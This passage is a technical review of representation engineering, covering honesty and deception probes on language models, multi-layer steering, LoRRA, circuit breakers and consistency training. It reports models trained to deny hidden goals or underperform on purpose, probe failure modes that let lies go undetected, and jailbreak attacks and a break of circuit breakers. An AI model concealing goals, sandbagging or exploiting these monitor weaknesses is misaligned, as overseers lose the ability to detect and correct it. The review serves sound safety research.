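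The reading vector for honesty distinguished held-out examples with an instruction to be honest from those with an instruction to be dishonest more than 90% of the time. This test is easy because the training examples differed in the same way. For other concepts, LAT's accuracy ranged from 72.5% for power to 92.6% for probability.

The results on misleading prompts are less favourable to LAT than Zou and colleagues' summary suggests. They conclude that a user's wrong guess affects LAT less than it affects the model's own ratings. They tested three model sizes on three datasets. With the default last token, LAT lost a smaller share of its accuracy than the ratings did in six of the nine comparisons and a larger share in three. One of the three was TruthfulQA at 7B, where LAT fell from 53.9% to 37.9% and the ratings from 32.2% to 27.3%. LAT lost a smaller share in all nine when it read the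 best of the tokens that name the concept, such as "happiness" or "truth", but this means choosing the token after seeing the results.

### Does a better reading mean that the model lies?

Zou and colleagues attribute the low standard scores on TruthfulQA largely to the model knowingly giving answers that differ from its internal concept of truth, which they call dishonesty. They also suggest that larger models may be less honest, because the standard score does not improve with size while the rating score does.

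The standard score adds up the log-probabilities of an answer's words, so it favours short answers and familiar wording. A text predictor should also assign high probability to the popular wrong answers in TruthfulQA, so a high score for one of them may just reflect how often people write it.

The rating method supports this reading, at least for the largest model. Asking the 70B model to rate the answers raised accuracy from 29.9% to 59.2%, closing about three quarters or more of the gap between the standard score and LAT. A model that rates a false answer as false when asked is hardly concealing that the answer is false. At 7B, asking for ratings closed almost none of the gap. The small model could be concealing more, but it could equally be bad at using a seven-step scale.

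Checking an answer is also a different task from producing one. LAT's template has the model judge how truthful a finished answer is, which may lead it to compute something that it doesn't compute when answering the question. In that case, the model could work out the truth when checking an answer without having "known" it when producing one. Steering towards honesty raises the standard score, so the directions have some influence on answers, but that doesn't show that the unsteered model was lying.

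A stricter test needs a definition of belief. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes a statement:

- The context clearly supports it, as when a tool has just returned that result.
- The model asserts it with high probability once the researcher removes a pressure to deny it.
- The model did well in training that it could not have done well in without learning it.

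The TruthfulQA gap does not meet the second criterion, since nobody identified a pressure and removed it. The third criterion may hold for well-known facts, but then the evidence for belief comes from the training data, and LAT adds nothing to it.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Road To Honest AI* went further, concluding that models that "hallucinate", for instance by inventing legal cases, are lying, because the honesty reading falls when they do it. The reading does fall, but there is another good explanation. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Levy, which found that classifiers built on Zou and colleagues' data mostly separate recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. A model that makes up a legal case isn't recalling a fact, so its score should drop whether or not it represents the case as false. The D- example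 is just as ambiguous, because an uncertain model could also give C and D nearly equal probabilities.

### False alarms and transfer on newer models

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research used the 2023 honesty data to train a probe, a linear classifier, at one layer to tell the honest instruction from the dishonest one. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not rely on whether the statement turned out to be true. They then tested the probe on harder scenarios, in which a model conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a test. It reached an AUROC above 0.96. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

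A working detector also needs a threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute and found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe classifies a response by its average score. Correcting this reduced the share of lies caught on a role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%. If one response in 1,000 were a lie, a detector that caught 73.2% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 14 honest responses for every lie it caught.

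In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents under pressure, a probe for falsified information reached an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a 2% false-alarm rate and 18.9% at 1%. The probe read layer 27 of GLM-4.7-Flash while that model processed transcripts that Google's Gemini had written. It therefore measured how one model represents another model's text, which is useful for auditing, but it could not have detected Gemini's own beliefs.

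Transfer to new settings is the other weak point. Natarajan and colleagues tested the Goldowsky-Dill probe on ten deception datasets with Gemma 2 9B, and its average AUROC was 0.689. On one dataset, where the model knows the answer but has a reason to lie, the probe scored 0.374, so it tended to rate lies as more honest than true answers. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A linear probe can therefore detect most of these kinds of deception in this model, but a direction learned from one kind often fails on another.

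To find out what most affects a probe's performance, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different settings. In Gemma, the wording of the honest and dishonest prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of layer only 2.7%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0% and 5.8%. This suggests that, once the layer is reasonable, time spent on the prompts improves performance more than time spent on the layer. It doesn't show that an early layer would do as well as a middle one, because they compared only layers 20, 25 and 31 in Gemma. Choosing the best prompt for each dataset raised the average AUROC to 0.797, but they used the test results to make that choice. The best single probe chosen on separate examples scored 0.721.

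Truth probes have transferred to new datasets better than deception probes. *How well do truth probes generalise?* tested probes on LLaMA-2-13B-Chat. On a new dataset, 36% of the methods kept more than 80% of the accuracy of a probe trained directly on that dataset, and the best kept 92%. Truth probably transfers better because factual questions resemble one another more than different forms of deception do, such as insider trading and flattery.

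One possible reason for the poor transfer is that deception has no single direction. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) fitted a direction, removed it from the hidden states, and repeated the process. They found about 20 usable directions in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in larger ones. This makes it unlikely that one vector per layer captures everything, though it doesn't prove that there are 100 kinds of deception, because one feature that correlates weakly with many others would leave similar traces.

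Probes are more accurate on larger models. Boxo and colleagues' probes were at chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion, and exceeded 90% on versions trained to reason. Cooney and colleagues found the same trend across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, using lies that the prompt had asked for or encouraged. But their best single-layer probe on GLM-5.1, a recent large model, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of only 0.91 after heavy tuning. They suggest multi-layer probes as one way to improve on this.

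### One layer against several

Averaging over layers helps if the layers make different mistakes. Suppose that a lie raises the score at each of K layers by the same amount, that the scores otherwise vary with standard deviation σ, and that the correlation between any two layers' errors is ρ. The average over the K layers keeps the full rise, while its standard deviation is

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

If errors were independent across layers (ρ = 0), averaging 20 layers would cut the noise to less than a quarter of a single layer's. With ρ = 0.9, averaging 20 layers would cut the noise by only 5%, and averaging five would cut it by 4%. Errors in neighbouring layers are likely to be highly correlated, because the residual stream carries most of each hidden state on to the next layer.

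The cleanest experiment fits this picture. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained logistic regression probes to tell factual from hallucinated answers, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets. They compared several ways of using the layers on the same data:

| Layers used | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| Best single layer, chosen with hindsight | 0.952 |
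| Five best layers on the training data, averaged | 0.954 |
| All layers, averaged | 0.944 |
| Layers combined by learned attention | 0.928 |

Averaging five good layers was better than the best single layer in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but never by more than 0.0086. Averaging is practical because nobody has to know the best layer in advance. Compared with the middle layer, a common default, it would reduce false positives by 15–20% at a setting that catches 90% of hallucinations. Averaging all the layers lost most of that gain, presumably because the uninformative ones diluted the rest. So Zou and colleagues' choice of a band of 20 middle layers was sensible in principle, though it may have been wider than necessary.

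The last row of the table is a more elaborate method from *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025). It treats a token's hidden states at successive layers as a sequence and trains a small transformer to identify which of them matter. Lee and colleagues ran the official code on their own data, and it did worse than both a plain average and the middle layer alone. Their test uses prepared pairs of factual and hallucinated answers, so the result may not hold for text that a model writes freely. The test also measures hallucination, which is not the same as lying.

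Reading a trait from several layers helps protect against choosing the wrong one, which is useful because the best layer varies. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, it was layer 14 for Llama, 16 for Mistral and 18 for Qwen. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) also reports that the best layer varies by model and task, with intermediate layers among the most informative. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) tests a truth probe on seven sizes of Qwen2.5 and places the best layer 64–80% of the way through the model at every size. But *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* reports that for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, the best layer in the same Qwen2.5 family moves from late in the small models to early in the large ones. A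 rule such as reading two thirds of the way through the model may therefore work for one trait and fail for another in the same model.

How well a trait can be read from a given layer also depends on the model's training. In the 2023 tests of LLaMA-2-7B, truthfulness could be read from almost all the middle and late layers of the chat version, but accuracy often declined in the later layers of the base version. A range of layers that works well for one version may therefore work poorly for the other.

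Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts from FIBS, their dataset of 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain statements that the model should know to be false. Every probe used the same six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. The simplest probe fits a separate linear classifier at each layer and averages their outputs. The "axial" probe is a small transformer that attends across both tokens and layers. The "EFC" probe joins the six hidden states at each token, then summarises them over the text.

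They tested these probes on agents with secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. With Kimi K3 as the agent, the averaged linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.89, while both joint probes reached 0.98. On the other large models, all the methods were within 0.05 of one another. The joint probes also did consistently better in a test where a hint led the model to abandon an answer it had given all ten times without the hint.

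The joint probes' advantage may not come from reading layers together, because they also differ from the linear probes in other ways. The linear probes read a single token, while the joint probes read the whole final exchange. The extra tokens alone could explain a lot of the gap. In the pre-generation hallucination study, a probe that learned which tokens to attend to beat a linear one by up to 23.1 points. The probes also differ in size. For Kimi K3, the six linear classifiers have about 43,000 parameters in total, and the axial probe has 8.1 million. The linear probes were also still improving at the highest learning rate tried, so better training might have narrowed the gap. Testing a single-layer version of the joint probes would be the obvious way to settle whether combining layers helps, but Hollinsworth and colleagues did not include one.

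In tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues, the best probe on each of the three largest agents flagged more harmful steps at a 1% false-alarm rate than Kimi K3 did when it read the agent's actions as a monitor. With the largest Qwen3.5 model as the agent, the difference was 25 to 28 percentage points. However, they set each threshold on the test data, which guarantees the 1% rate on that data. In use, a threshold has to come from earlier data, and the correction to the Apollo probe shows how much can change with the threshold. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false positives may be a problem in deployment.

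### Models trained to lie

In most of these tests, the model lies because a prompt asks it to. A model that has acquired a hidden goal in training and denies it is more worrying. Cooney and colleagues built 13 such models from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. One of them treats every user as female and reasons accordingly in its chain of thought (the working it writes before answering), but denies having this belief when asked.

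The Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these models, close to guessing. A probe that reads the model's answer to the follow-up question "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Part of the problem is again the threshold, because both probes had an AUROC of 0.75, which means they still tended to rank lies above honest answers.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tried their six-layer axial probe on seven models of the same kinds and one of their own. For five of the eight, it separated false denials of a real goal from honest denials of an absent one with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997. That is a large improvement on single-layer probes, but the probe also had far more training data, and the test included only lies that were visible in the chain of thought. On these models, reading the hidden states offered no clear advantage over the much simpler method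 of asking the model whether it had responded truthfully and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The simpler method gave a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the axial probe.

One of the eight models promotes a fictional cloud provider to business customers and denies doing so, but behaves normally towards users of the free version. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers at a 2% false-alarm rate. When the model gave the same denials to free users, the probe flagged 2% of them. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model in some sense doesn't "believe" it has the goal of promoting the provider while it is serving free users. If so, an audit would miss the goal unless it happened to test the model in its role with business customers.

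They explain their one clear failure in a similar way. On a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose, the probe's AUROC was only 0.63, but it rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the bad behaviour. They conclude that the model did not necessarily believe it had the goal until then, and they support this with a separate tool that answers questions about hidden states. The explanation is plausible, but it is hard to rule out that the probe simply missed the lie. Cooney and colleagues describe the underlying problem as circular. Showing that a model is lying requires showing that it believes something else, which is itself a form of lie detection, so the available test cases are lies that some method can already detect.

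## Steering a trait at several layers

Accurate readings don't show that a direction influences what a model writes, so researchers also have to intervene on it.

### Four kinds of evidence

Zou and colleagues distinguish four kinds of experiment on a direction:

| Kind | What the researcher does | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Predicts the trait from the scores, on familiar and new data | The direction tracks the trait |
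| Manipulation | Strengthens or weakens activity along the direction and compares the result with the unsteered model | The direction influences behaviour |
| Termination | Removes the direction and measures the loss in performance | The model needs the direction |
| Recovery | Removes the trait completely, then restores only this direction | The direction is enough by itself |

Termination resembles the study of brain lesions, and recovery resembles experiments in which geneticists restore a missing gene.

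In the happiness experiment, the direction from logistic regression was best for reading the trait but barely steered the model, while the difference in means did well throughout. The experiment included the first three kinds of test but not a recovery test, so it doesn't show that any of these directions is sufficient.

A direction can be good for reading a trait but bad for steering it. Suppose a trait moves the hidden state by 1 along the first of two axes, and an unrelated feature of varying strength n moves it by n along the first axis and 0.1n along the second. The score h₁ − 10h₂ cancels the unrelated feature, so a classifier that uses it makes no mistakes. But its direction, (1, −10), lies almost entirely along the second axis, so adding a vector of length 1 in that direction moves the state only 0.1 along the trait's axis. With enough data, the difference in means gives (1, 0). Reading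 with this vector is less accurate because the unrelated feature adds noise to the scores, but adding it moves the state exactly as the trait does. Zou and colleagues did not investigate whether this happened with their logistic regression vector.

The manipulation score in that experiment is coarse because it records only which of two continuations was more positive, not by how much. A vector that made every continuation slightly more cheerful would score 100%, the same as one that made them all ecstatic. The score also doesn't penalise incoherent text.

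A failed termination test, in which removing a direction does little harm, doesn't rule out that the direction affects the model's output. The vector from "Love" minus "Hate" steered well, even though removing it did little harm. This can happen if a model stores the same information along several directions, because pushing on one can change the text, but removing it leaves the others in place.

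### Fixed vectors and contrast vectors

Zou and colleagues call the vector or matrix that changes the hidden states a "controller". The simplest controller is the set of reading vectors that LAT has already found. The researcher picks target layers and adds a multiple of each layer's reading vector to that layer's hidden states. The vectors are the same for every input, which Zou and colleagues see as a likely weakness, since the best way to make an answer about geography more honest may not suit an answer about a crime.

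A contrast vector is specific to each input. To steer towards truthfulness, the researcher runs the same question and answer under two prompts, "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer", and subtracts the second set of hidden states from the first. This requires no fitting beforehand, but the model has to process every input several times.

Using contrast vectors at several layers creates a further difficulty. A change at layer 10 alters the hidden states at layer 13, so a contrast vector that the researcher computed for layer 13 beforehand no longer matches the states it will modify. Zou and colleagues expect this to weaken the effect, and they therefore work upwards through the model:

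1. Compute the contrast vector at the earliest target layer.
2. Multiply it by the coefficient and add it at that layer.
3. With this change in place, compute a new contrast vector at the next target layer and add it there.
4. Repeat until the last target layer.

Reading vectors have the same mismatch, because LAT fits all of them on the unsteered model. The 2023 method does not correct for it.

### LoRRA

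Low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA) moves the cost from use to training. It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes a weight matrix W and trains a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

B and A are thin matrices. Zou and colleagues used corrections of rank 8, so for a matrix of 5,120 by 5,120 numbers, B and A together hold about 82,000 numbers, compared with the 26 million in the full matrix. LoRRA trains these corrections, called adapters, to bring the hidden states close to a steered target, whereas ordinary LoRA trains them to make the model produce particular text.

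Each training example is an instruction with a response, taken from a general dataset such as Alpaca. LoRRA puts it into three templates: a neutral version x, a version x⁺ that asks for the trait, and a version x⁻ that asks for its opposite. At each target layer l, the target is

tₗ = R(M, l, x) + α[R(M, l, x⁺) − R(M, l, x⁻)] + βrₗ

R(M, l, x) is the hidden state of the original, frozen model M at layer l for the neutral input, and serves as the starting point. The expression in square brackets is the contrast vector for this example, and α sets its strength. The last term, rₗ, is an optional reading vector with its own strength β. The loss then adds up the distances from the target over all the target layers:

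loss = Σₗ ‖m(R(M_LoRA, l, x) − tₗ)‖

M_LoRA is the model with adapters, and m is a mask that excludes every position before the response. The adapted model receives only the neutral version as input, so it has to learn to behave as if it had been prompted to show the trait.

In the TruthfulQA experiments, α was 5 and β was 0, so LoRRA learned from contrast vectors and not reading vectors. Training took 40 to 80 steps, with 16 examples per step. Zou and colleagues attached adapters only to attention weights. They used every third layer from 10 to 37 in the 13B model, and every second layer from 10 to 18 in the 7B model because its later layers were unstable.

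LoRRA sets a target for the hidden state at each layer. If the adapter at layer 10 has already moved the state far enough to meet the target at layer 13, the loss at layer 13 is zero. In contrast, when a researcher adds vectors directly, each one adds to the effect of the earlier ones, so the total change can be larger than intended. LoRRA's α of 5 therefore can't be compared with a coefficient for added vectors.

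After training, the adapters can be merged into the model's weights, so they add no computation at inference. Merging removes the ability to switch steering on and off for each request, which Wehner and colleagues list among the advantages of representation engineering. They also write that no representation engineering method needs additional inference steps, but contrast vectors do.

### Three operators

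A controller can change a hidden state in more than one way. Zou and colleagues use three operators, here with any coefficient already included in v:

- **Addition:** h′ = h ± v
- **Sign-dependent addition:** h′ = h + sign(h · v)v
- **Projection:** h′ = h − [(h · v)/‖v‖²]v

If v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, the hidden state (2, 1) has a score of 2. Addition gives (2.6, 1.8) and raises the score to 3. Projection gives (0.8, −0.6), whose score is 0. Sign-dependent addition gives the same result as plain addition here because the score is positive. But for the hidden state (−2, 1), whose score is −0.4, it subtracts v and lowers the score to −1.4, which strengthens the judgement already represented in the hidden state.

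Sign-dependent addition works only if the two cases have scores of opposite sign. Hidden states often share a large component, and if that component makes every input's score positive, the operator always adds v, as plain addition does.

Removing a trait by projection does not require choosing a steering strength, but projecting at only one layer may not keep the trait out. The next layer adds its own update to the residual stream, which can reintroduce the trait. This is a reason to project at several layers.

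### Results on TruthfulQA

Zou and colleagues compared four controllers on the MC1 version of TruthfulQA, using the standard scoring. The table gives the percentage of questions that LLaMA-2-Chat got right.

| Controller | 7B | 13B | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 35.9 | None |
| ActAdd (a variant) | 33.7 | 38.8 | Not stated |
| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 | Not stated |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 | Every third layer, 8 to 29 (7B) or 10 to 37 (13B) |
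| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 | Adapters at 5 layers (7B) or 10 layers (13B) |

Contrast vectors did best, with gains of 16.9 and 18.1 points, but they took more than three times the usual computation. LoRRA achieved about two thirds of the gain with almost no extra computation. Fixed reading vectors helped much less, and on the 7B model they barely beat ActAdd.

The coefficient for contrast vectors was 0.25 at each layer. Zou and colleagues chose the coefficient and the layers by maximising the probability of truthful answers on a small set of examples that the model had generated. They also found that telling the model to be truthful did not raise the standard score, even though the contrast vectors come from such an instruction. One explanation is that steering has a stronger effect than the prompt. Adding a quarter of the contrast vector at each of ten layers could amount to 2.5 times the vector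 if none of the additions faded or cancelled.

The two best methods in the table both steer many layers, but the methods also differ in the controller they use. A contrast vector depends on the input, a reading vector is the same for every input, and LoRRA changes the model's weights. The 2023 paper has no experiment that keeps the controller fixed and varies only the number of layers, so we can't tell from its results how much of the gain came from steering several layers.

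The evidence on free text consists of examples. A model correctly answered a question about the world's highest mountain, but gave a false answer once Zou and colleagues subtracted the honesty vectors. In another conversation, adding the vectors made the model answer truthfully even though the prompt told it to lie.

Andy Zou gave a less tidy example in a talk, *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*. When asked what it would tell the police after killing someone, the unsteered model claimed to have been at home. When steered towards honesty, it said that it was a lawyer and wasn't going to say anything. Zou remarked that this is technically not lying. The model still avoided confessing, so steering a model towards honesty may make it evasive rather than forthcoming.

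### Results on other traits

MACHIAVELLI is a benchmark of text-based games that scores players on points earned, power gained and immoral acts. Zou and colleagues trained some LoRRA adapters to promote both power-seeking and immorality and others to suppress both, and averaged the results over 30 games.

| Model | Steering | Reward | Power | Immorality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Towards the traits | 16.8 | 108.0 | 110.0 |
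| 7B | None | 19.5 | 106.2 | 100.2 |
| 7B | Away from the traits | 19.4 | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| 13B | Towards the traits | 17.6 | 105.5 | 97.6 |
| 13B | None | 17.7 | 105.4 | 96.6 |
| 13B | Away from the traits | 18.8 | 99.9 | 92.4 |

Steering away from the traits lowered both scores by a modest 4% to 7% without reducing the reward, and steering the 13B model towards the traits changed almost nothing. Still, the result shows that an adapter trained on ordinary instructions can affect choices in a long game.

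The harmfulness experiment on Vicuna-13B compared two operators on 250 harmless and 250 harmful instructions. Each cell gives the percentage of harmless instructions the model followed, then the percentage of harmful ones it refused.

| Operator | No attack | Manual jailbreak | Adversarial suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 / 99 | 98 / 65 | 98 / 16 |
| Addition | 86 / 99 | 95 / 78 | 92 / 81 |
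| Sign-dependent addition | 88 / 99 | 96 / 84 | 92 / 83 |

Zou and colleagues expected plain addition to make every instruction look harmful, so they prefer the sign-dependent version. That version did better in every column, but the gap is clear only for the manual jailbreak. Without an attack, steering gained nothing and the model followed 6 to 8 points fewer harmless instructions, so their claim that it stays just as likely to follow them is too generous.

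In the memorisation experiment, subtracting the vector sharply reduced word-for-word quotation, but adding it also slightly reduced the share of exact completions, from 89% to 82% or 85%. Although the share had little room to rise, its fall suggests that reversing a direction that suppresses a behaviour won't necessarily strengthen that behaviour.

To reduce bias, Zou and colleagues derived vectors from racial stereotypes and subtracted them at intermediate layers of LLaMA-2-13B-Chat. They then asked the model to describe patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. Mentions of women fell from 97% to 55%, and mentions of black women from 60% to 13%, so the vectors affected gender as well as race. With stronger steering, the two sexes settled at 50% each. The right proportion depends on who gets the disease, so an even split is not necessarily accurate.

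They also edited single facts. After they added a vector that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it still placed the Louvre in Paris. Adding emotion vectors at the layers with the best readings also changed how readily a model refused requests.

### From LoRRA to circuit breakers

Like LoRRA, several later methods train small weight changes with a loss on hidden states, but they use different targets. *Representation Tuning* (2024), among the closest to LoRRA, fine-tunes LLaMA-2-13B-Chat on a combined loss. One part rewards similarity between the model's hidden states and honesty vectors, and the other is an ordinary loss on the text. Tuning had a stronger effect than adding the same vectors during use, and the tuned model generalised better than one trained on text alone. Tuning was especially effective at making the model untruthful.

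The best-known successor is the circuit breaker, described by Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Refusal training teaches a model to refuse at the beginning of its reply, so an attack that gets past that point often obtains the whole harmful answer. Circuit breakers are therefore designed to disrupt the hidden states that the model needs while it writes harmful text, whatever the prompt.

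Their method, representation rerouting, uses LoRRA with two datasets. The first contains harmful text, and the second contains ordinary conversations and proper refusals, which should stay as they are. The losses are

L_harm = max(0, cos(R_orig, R_new))

L_keep = ‖R_orig − R_new‖

R_orig and R_new are the hidden states of the original and the adapted model on the same text. Their cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training on L_harm turns the hidden states for harmful text until they are at right angles to the originals. Because of the maximum with 0, turning them further does not lower the loss. L_keep keeps the hidden states for other text close to the originals. The weight on L_harm falls by half during training, while the weight on L_keep rises from zero until the two are equal.

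LoRRA, the 2023 method, needs a direction for a trait because it moves hidden states towards that trait. Rerouting only moves them away from where they were, so it needs examples of the unwanted text but no contrast pairs. An earlier unlearning method called RMU pushed hidden states towards one fixed random vector, but when Zou and colleagues tried a loss of that kind, training failed to converge.

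They applied the loss at layers 10 and 20. When an attacker had supplied the first words of a harmful reply, the hidden states of Llama-3-8B began to diverge sharply from the original model's at layer 10. The divergence began while the model was still processing the supplied words. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests with which each model complied.

| Attack | Mistral-7B | With rerouting | Llama-3-8B | With rerouting |
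|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Attacker starts the reply | 95.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Adversarial suffix | 88.7 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Another model rewrites the request | 69.5 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Steering vector against refusal | 73.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average of all ten settings | 76.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

Compliance fell by 87% in Mistral and 90% in Llama-3, although training had used none of these attacks. Scores on general benchmarks fell by less than 1%, but those benchmarks don't measure the refusal rate on ordinary user requests, which rose from 2.2% to 6.2% in Llama-3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% in Mistral. Protection was strongest for kinds of harm close to those in the training data.

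Much of this benefit is available without changing the weights at all. As an alternative, the same team trained a classifier on the hidden states of a single layer and stopped the reply as soon as it flagged a token. They matched its false alarms to the over-refusal of the rerouted model. Over five settings, average compliance was as follows:

| Defence | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6 | 32.6 |
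| Linear classifier | 19.0 | 9.0 |
| Small neural classifier | 14.3 | 6.8 |
| Rerouting | 11.2 | 3.1 |

Rerouting produced the larger reduction, but a linear reading at one layer achieved most of it. The comparison favours the classifiers in one respect, because the attackers did not know about them or try to evade them.

### How circuit breakers have fared

Gray Swan AI, the company where much of this work was done, held a public jailbreaking competition with 25 models. In his talk, Zou reported that participants broke all the other models in the first hour or so, while some versions of Cygnet, a Llama-3 model with circuit breakers, were still unbroken after a month. Cygnet also uses other techniques, so this result can't be attributed to circuit breakers alone. Participants could only send text to the models, and Zou thought someone with access to the weights could probably get around the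 defence, for instance by fine-tuning.

The defence was less robust to attackers with that kind of access than originally claimed. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, modified an attack that the defence had seemed to resist and reached a 100% success rate. The attack directly alters a model's internal inputs, which users of a commercial chatbot can't do, so the result matters most for models with public weights.

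Circuit breakers have nevertheless become a common baseline. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which tries to preserve refusals when users fine-tune a model, and *BarrierSteer* (2026), which steers during generation, both compare against them. In its version of the baseline, *BarrierSteer* uses adapters to change the weights of 21 layers (0 to 20) but applies the rerouting loss only at layer 20, while the original applied it at layers 10 and 20.

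Other successors use steering vectors in training. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) builds its loss from differences between hidden states for safe and unsafe text, and reports that the result generalises to new kinds of input and preserves the model's reasoning ability. *VSPO* (2026) builds on GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *VSPO* uses steering vectors to make these responses vary more in the chosen trait, which gives training a wider range to select from. The aim is to change the model lastingly, so that it doesn't need a steering vector when it is used.

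### Training for consistent hidden states

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) use a training target that needs no trait vector and no harmful examples. They pair a clean prompt, such as a plain question, with a wrapped one that adds a misleading cue, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer. Activation consistency training (ACT) then trains the model so that its hidden states on the wrapped prompt match the original model's hidden states on the clean one. The loss is the squared distance between the two sets of hidden states, averaged over all layers and the tokens that the two prompts share at the end.

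ACT amounts to a special case of LoRRA's target. Let the wrapped prompt serve as both x and x⁻, let the clean prompt serve as x⁺, and set α to 1 and β to 0. The target becomes

R(wrapped) + [R(clean) − R(wrapped)] = R(clean)

which is the ACT target. The contrast vector here is whatever the misleading cue took away, and the training puts exactly that much back.

Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea with activation patching, which here meant copying hidden states from the clean run into the wrapped run. Unlike the 2023 comparisons, this test kept the controller the same and changed the number of layers. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, avoided agreeing with the user's wrong answer 49% of the time without patching, 65% with patching at layer 20 only, and 86% with patching at every layer. They concluded that enforcing consistency at all layers is better than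 enforcing it at one.

The gain from 65% to 86% is evidence for covering several layers, but it probably doesn't come from a stronger combined push. Once every position in the prompt has its clean hidden state at layer 20, all later layers compute clean states for the prompt too, so patching them changes nothing. The extra benefit must come from patching the layers before 20, where the reply's tokens could otherwise still attend to states that contain the misleading cue. Layer 20 was also the only single layer tested, so an earlier one might have done better than 65%.

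In training, ACT reduced sycophancy about as well as a simpler method that trains the model to give the same text response to both prompts, but the simpler method worked better against jailbreaks. ACT matches hidden states only over the prompts' shared ending, because matching them at all token positions made training unstable. This is a handicap when a jailbreak adds its text at the end of a prompt, since little shared ending remains.

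Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, extended the comparison to more problems and two more internal targets. One target is the pattern of attention, and the other is activity inside the feed-forward networks. Both apply to every layer, as ACT does. The results depended heavily on the problem:

- **Sycophancy:** both new targets did much better than training on text, and ACT did best on one of the two tests.
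- **Frustration:** in conversations where the user keeps rejecting the model's answers, training on text almost eliminated expressions of distress. All three internal targets made them more frequent than in the untrained model.
- **Replies that the attacker starts:** training on text removed the attack's effect completely, while the internal targets gave almost no training signal.

The failure on attacker-started replies probably occurs because the attacker's words come after the request, and a token's hidden state in a transformer depends only on that token and the ones before it. The hidden states for the shared request are therefore identical with and without the attack at every layer, so the loss has no difference to reduce. Circuit breakers do well against the same attack because their loss applies to the harmful reply itself.

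Gautam and colleagues also found that ACT and the two new methods act through the same linear pathway in the residual stream, although they supervise different parts of the model. Training on text uses a different direction.

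## Why adding vectors at several layers differs from adding one

A vector added at layer 15 changes what later layers compute, so a second vector added at layer 16 is added to an output that the first has already changed. When the shifts are small, a linear approximation gives a usable estimate of their combined effect.

### The first-order effect

Take a single token position, and let δₗ be the difference that steering has made to its hidden state by the end of layer l. The next layer copies δₗ and also changes its own update in response. For a small shift, the change in the update is roughly proportional to the shift, so

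δₗ₊₁ ≈ δₗ + Uₗ₊₁δₗ = (I + Uₗ₊₁)δₗ

The identity matrix I represents the copying. Uₗ₊₁ is a matrix of partial derivatives, whose entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th number of the update per unit change in the j-th number of the hidden state.

Now suppose that a researcher adds α₁₅v₁₅ after layer 15, α₁₆v₁₆ after layer 16 and α₁₇v₁₇ after layer 17. Applying the rule at each step gives

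δ₁₇ ≈ (I + U₁₇)(I + U₁₆)α₁₅v₁₅ + (I + U₁₇)α₁₆v₁₆ + α₁₇v₁₇

Each vector picks up one matrix for every later layer that processes it. Continuing to the last layer, L, gives the general formula:

Δh_L ≈ Σₗ αₗJₗvₗ

Δh_L is the shift in the final hidden state, and the sum runs over the steered layers. αₗ and vₗ are the coefficient and the vector at layer l. Jₗ is the Jacobian of all the layers after l, the matrix that gives their linearised effect on a change made at layer l. It is the product of those layers' individual Jacobians. No layers come after the last one, so J_L = I.

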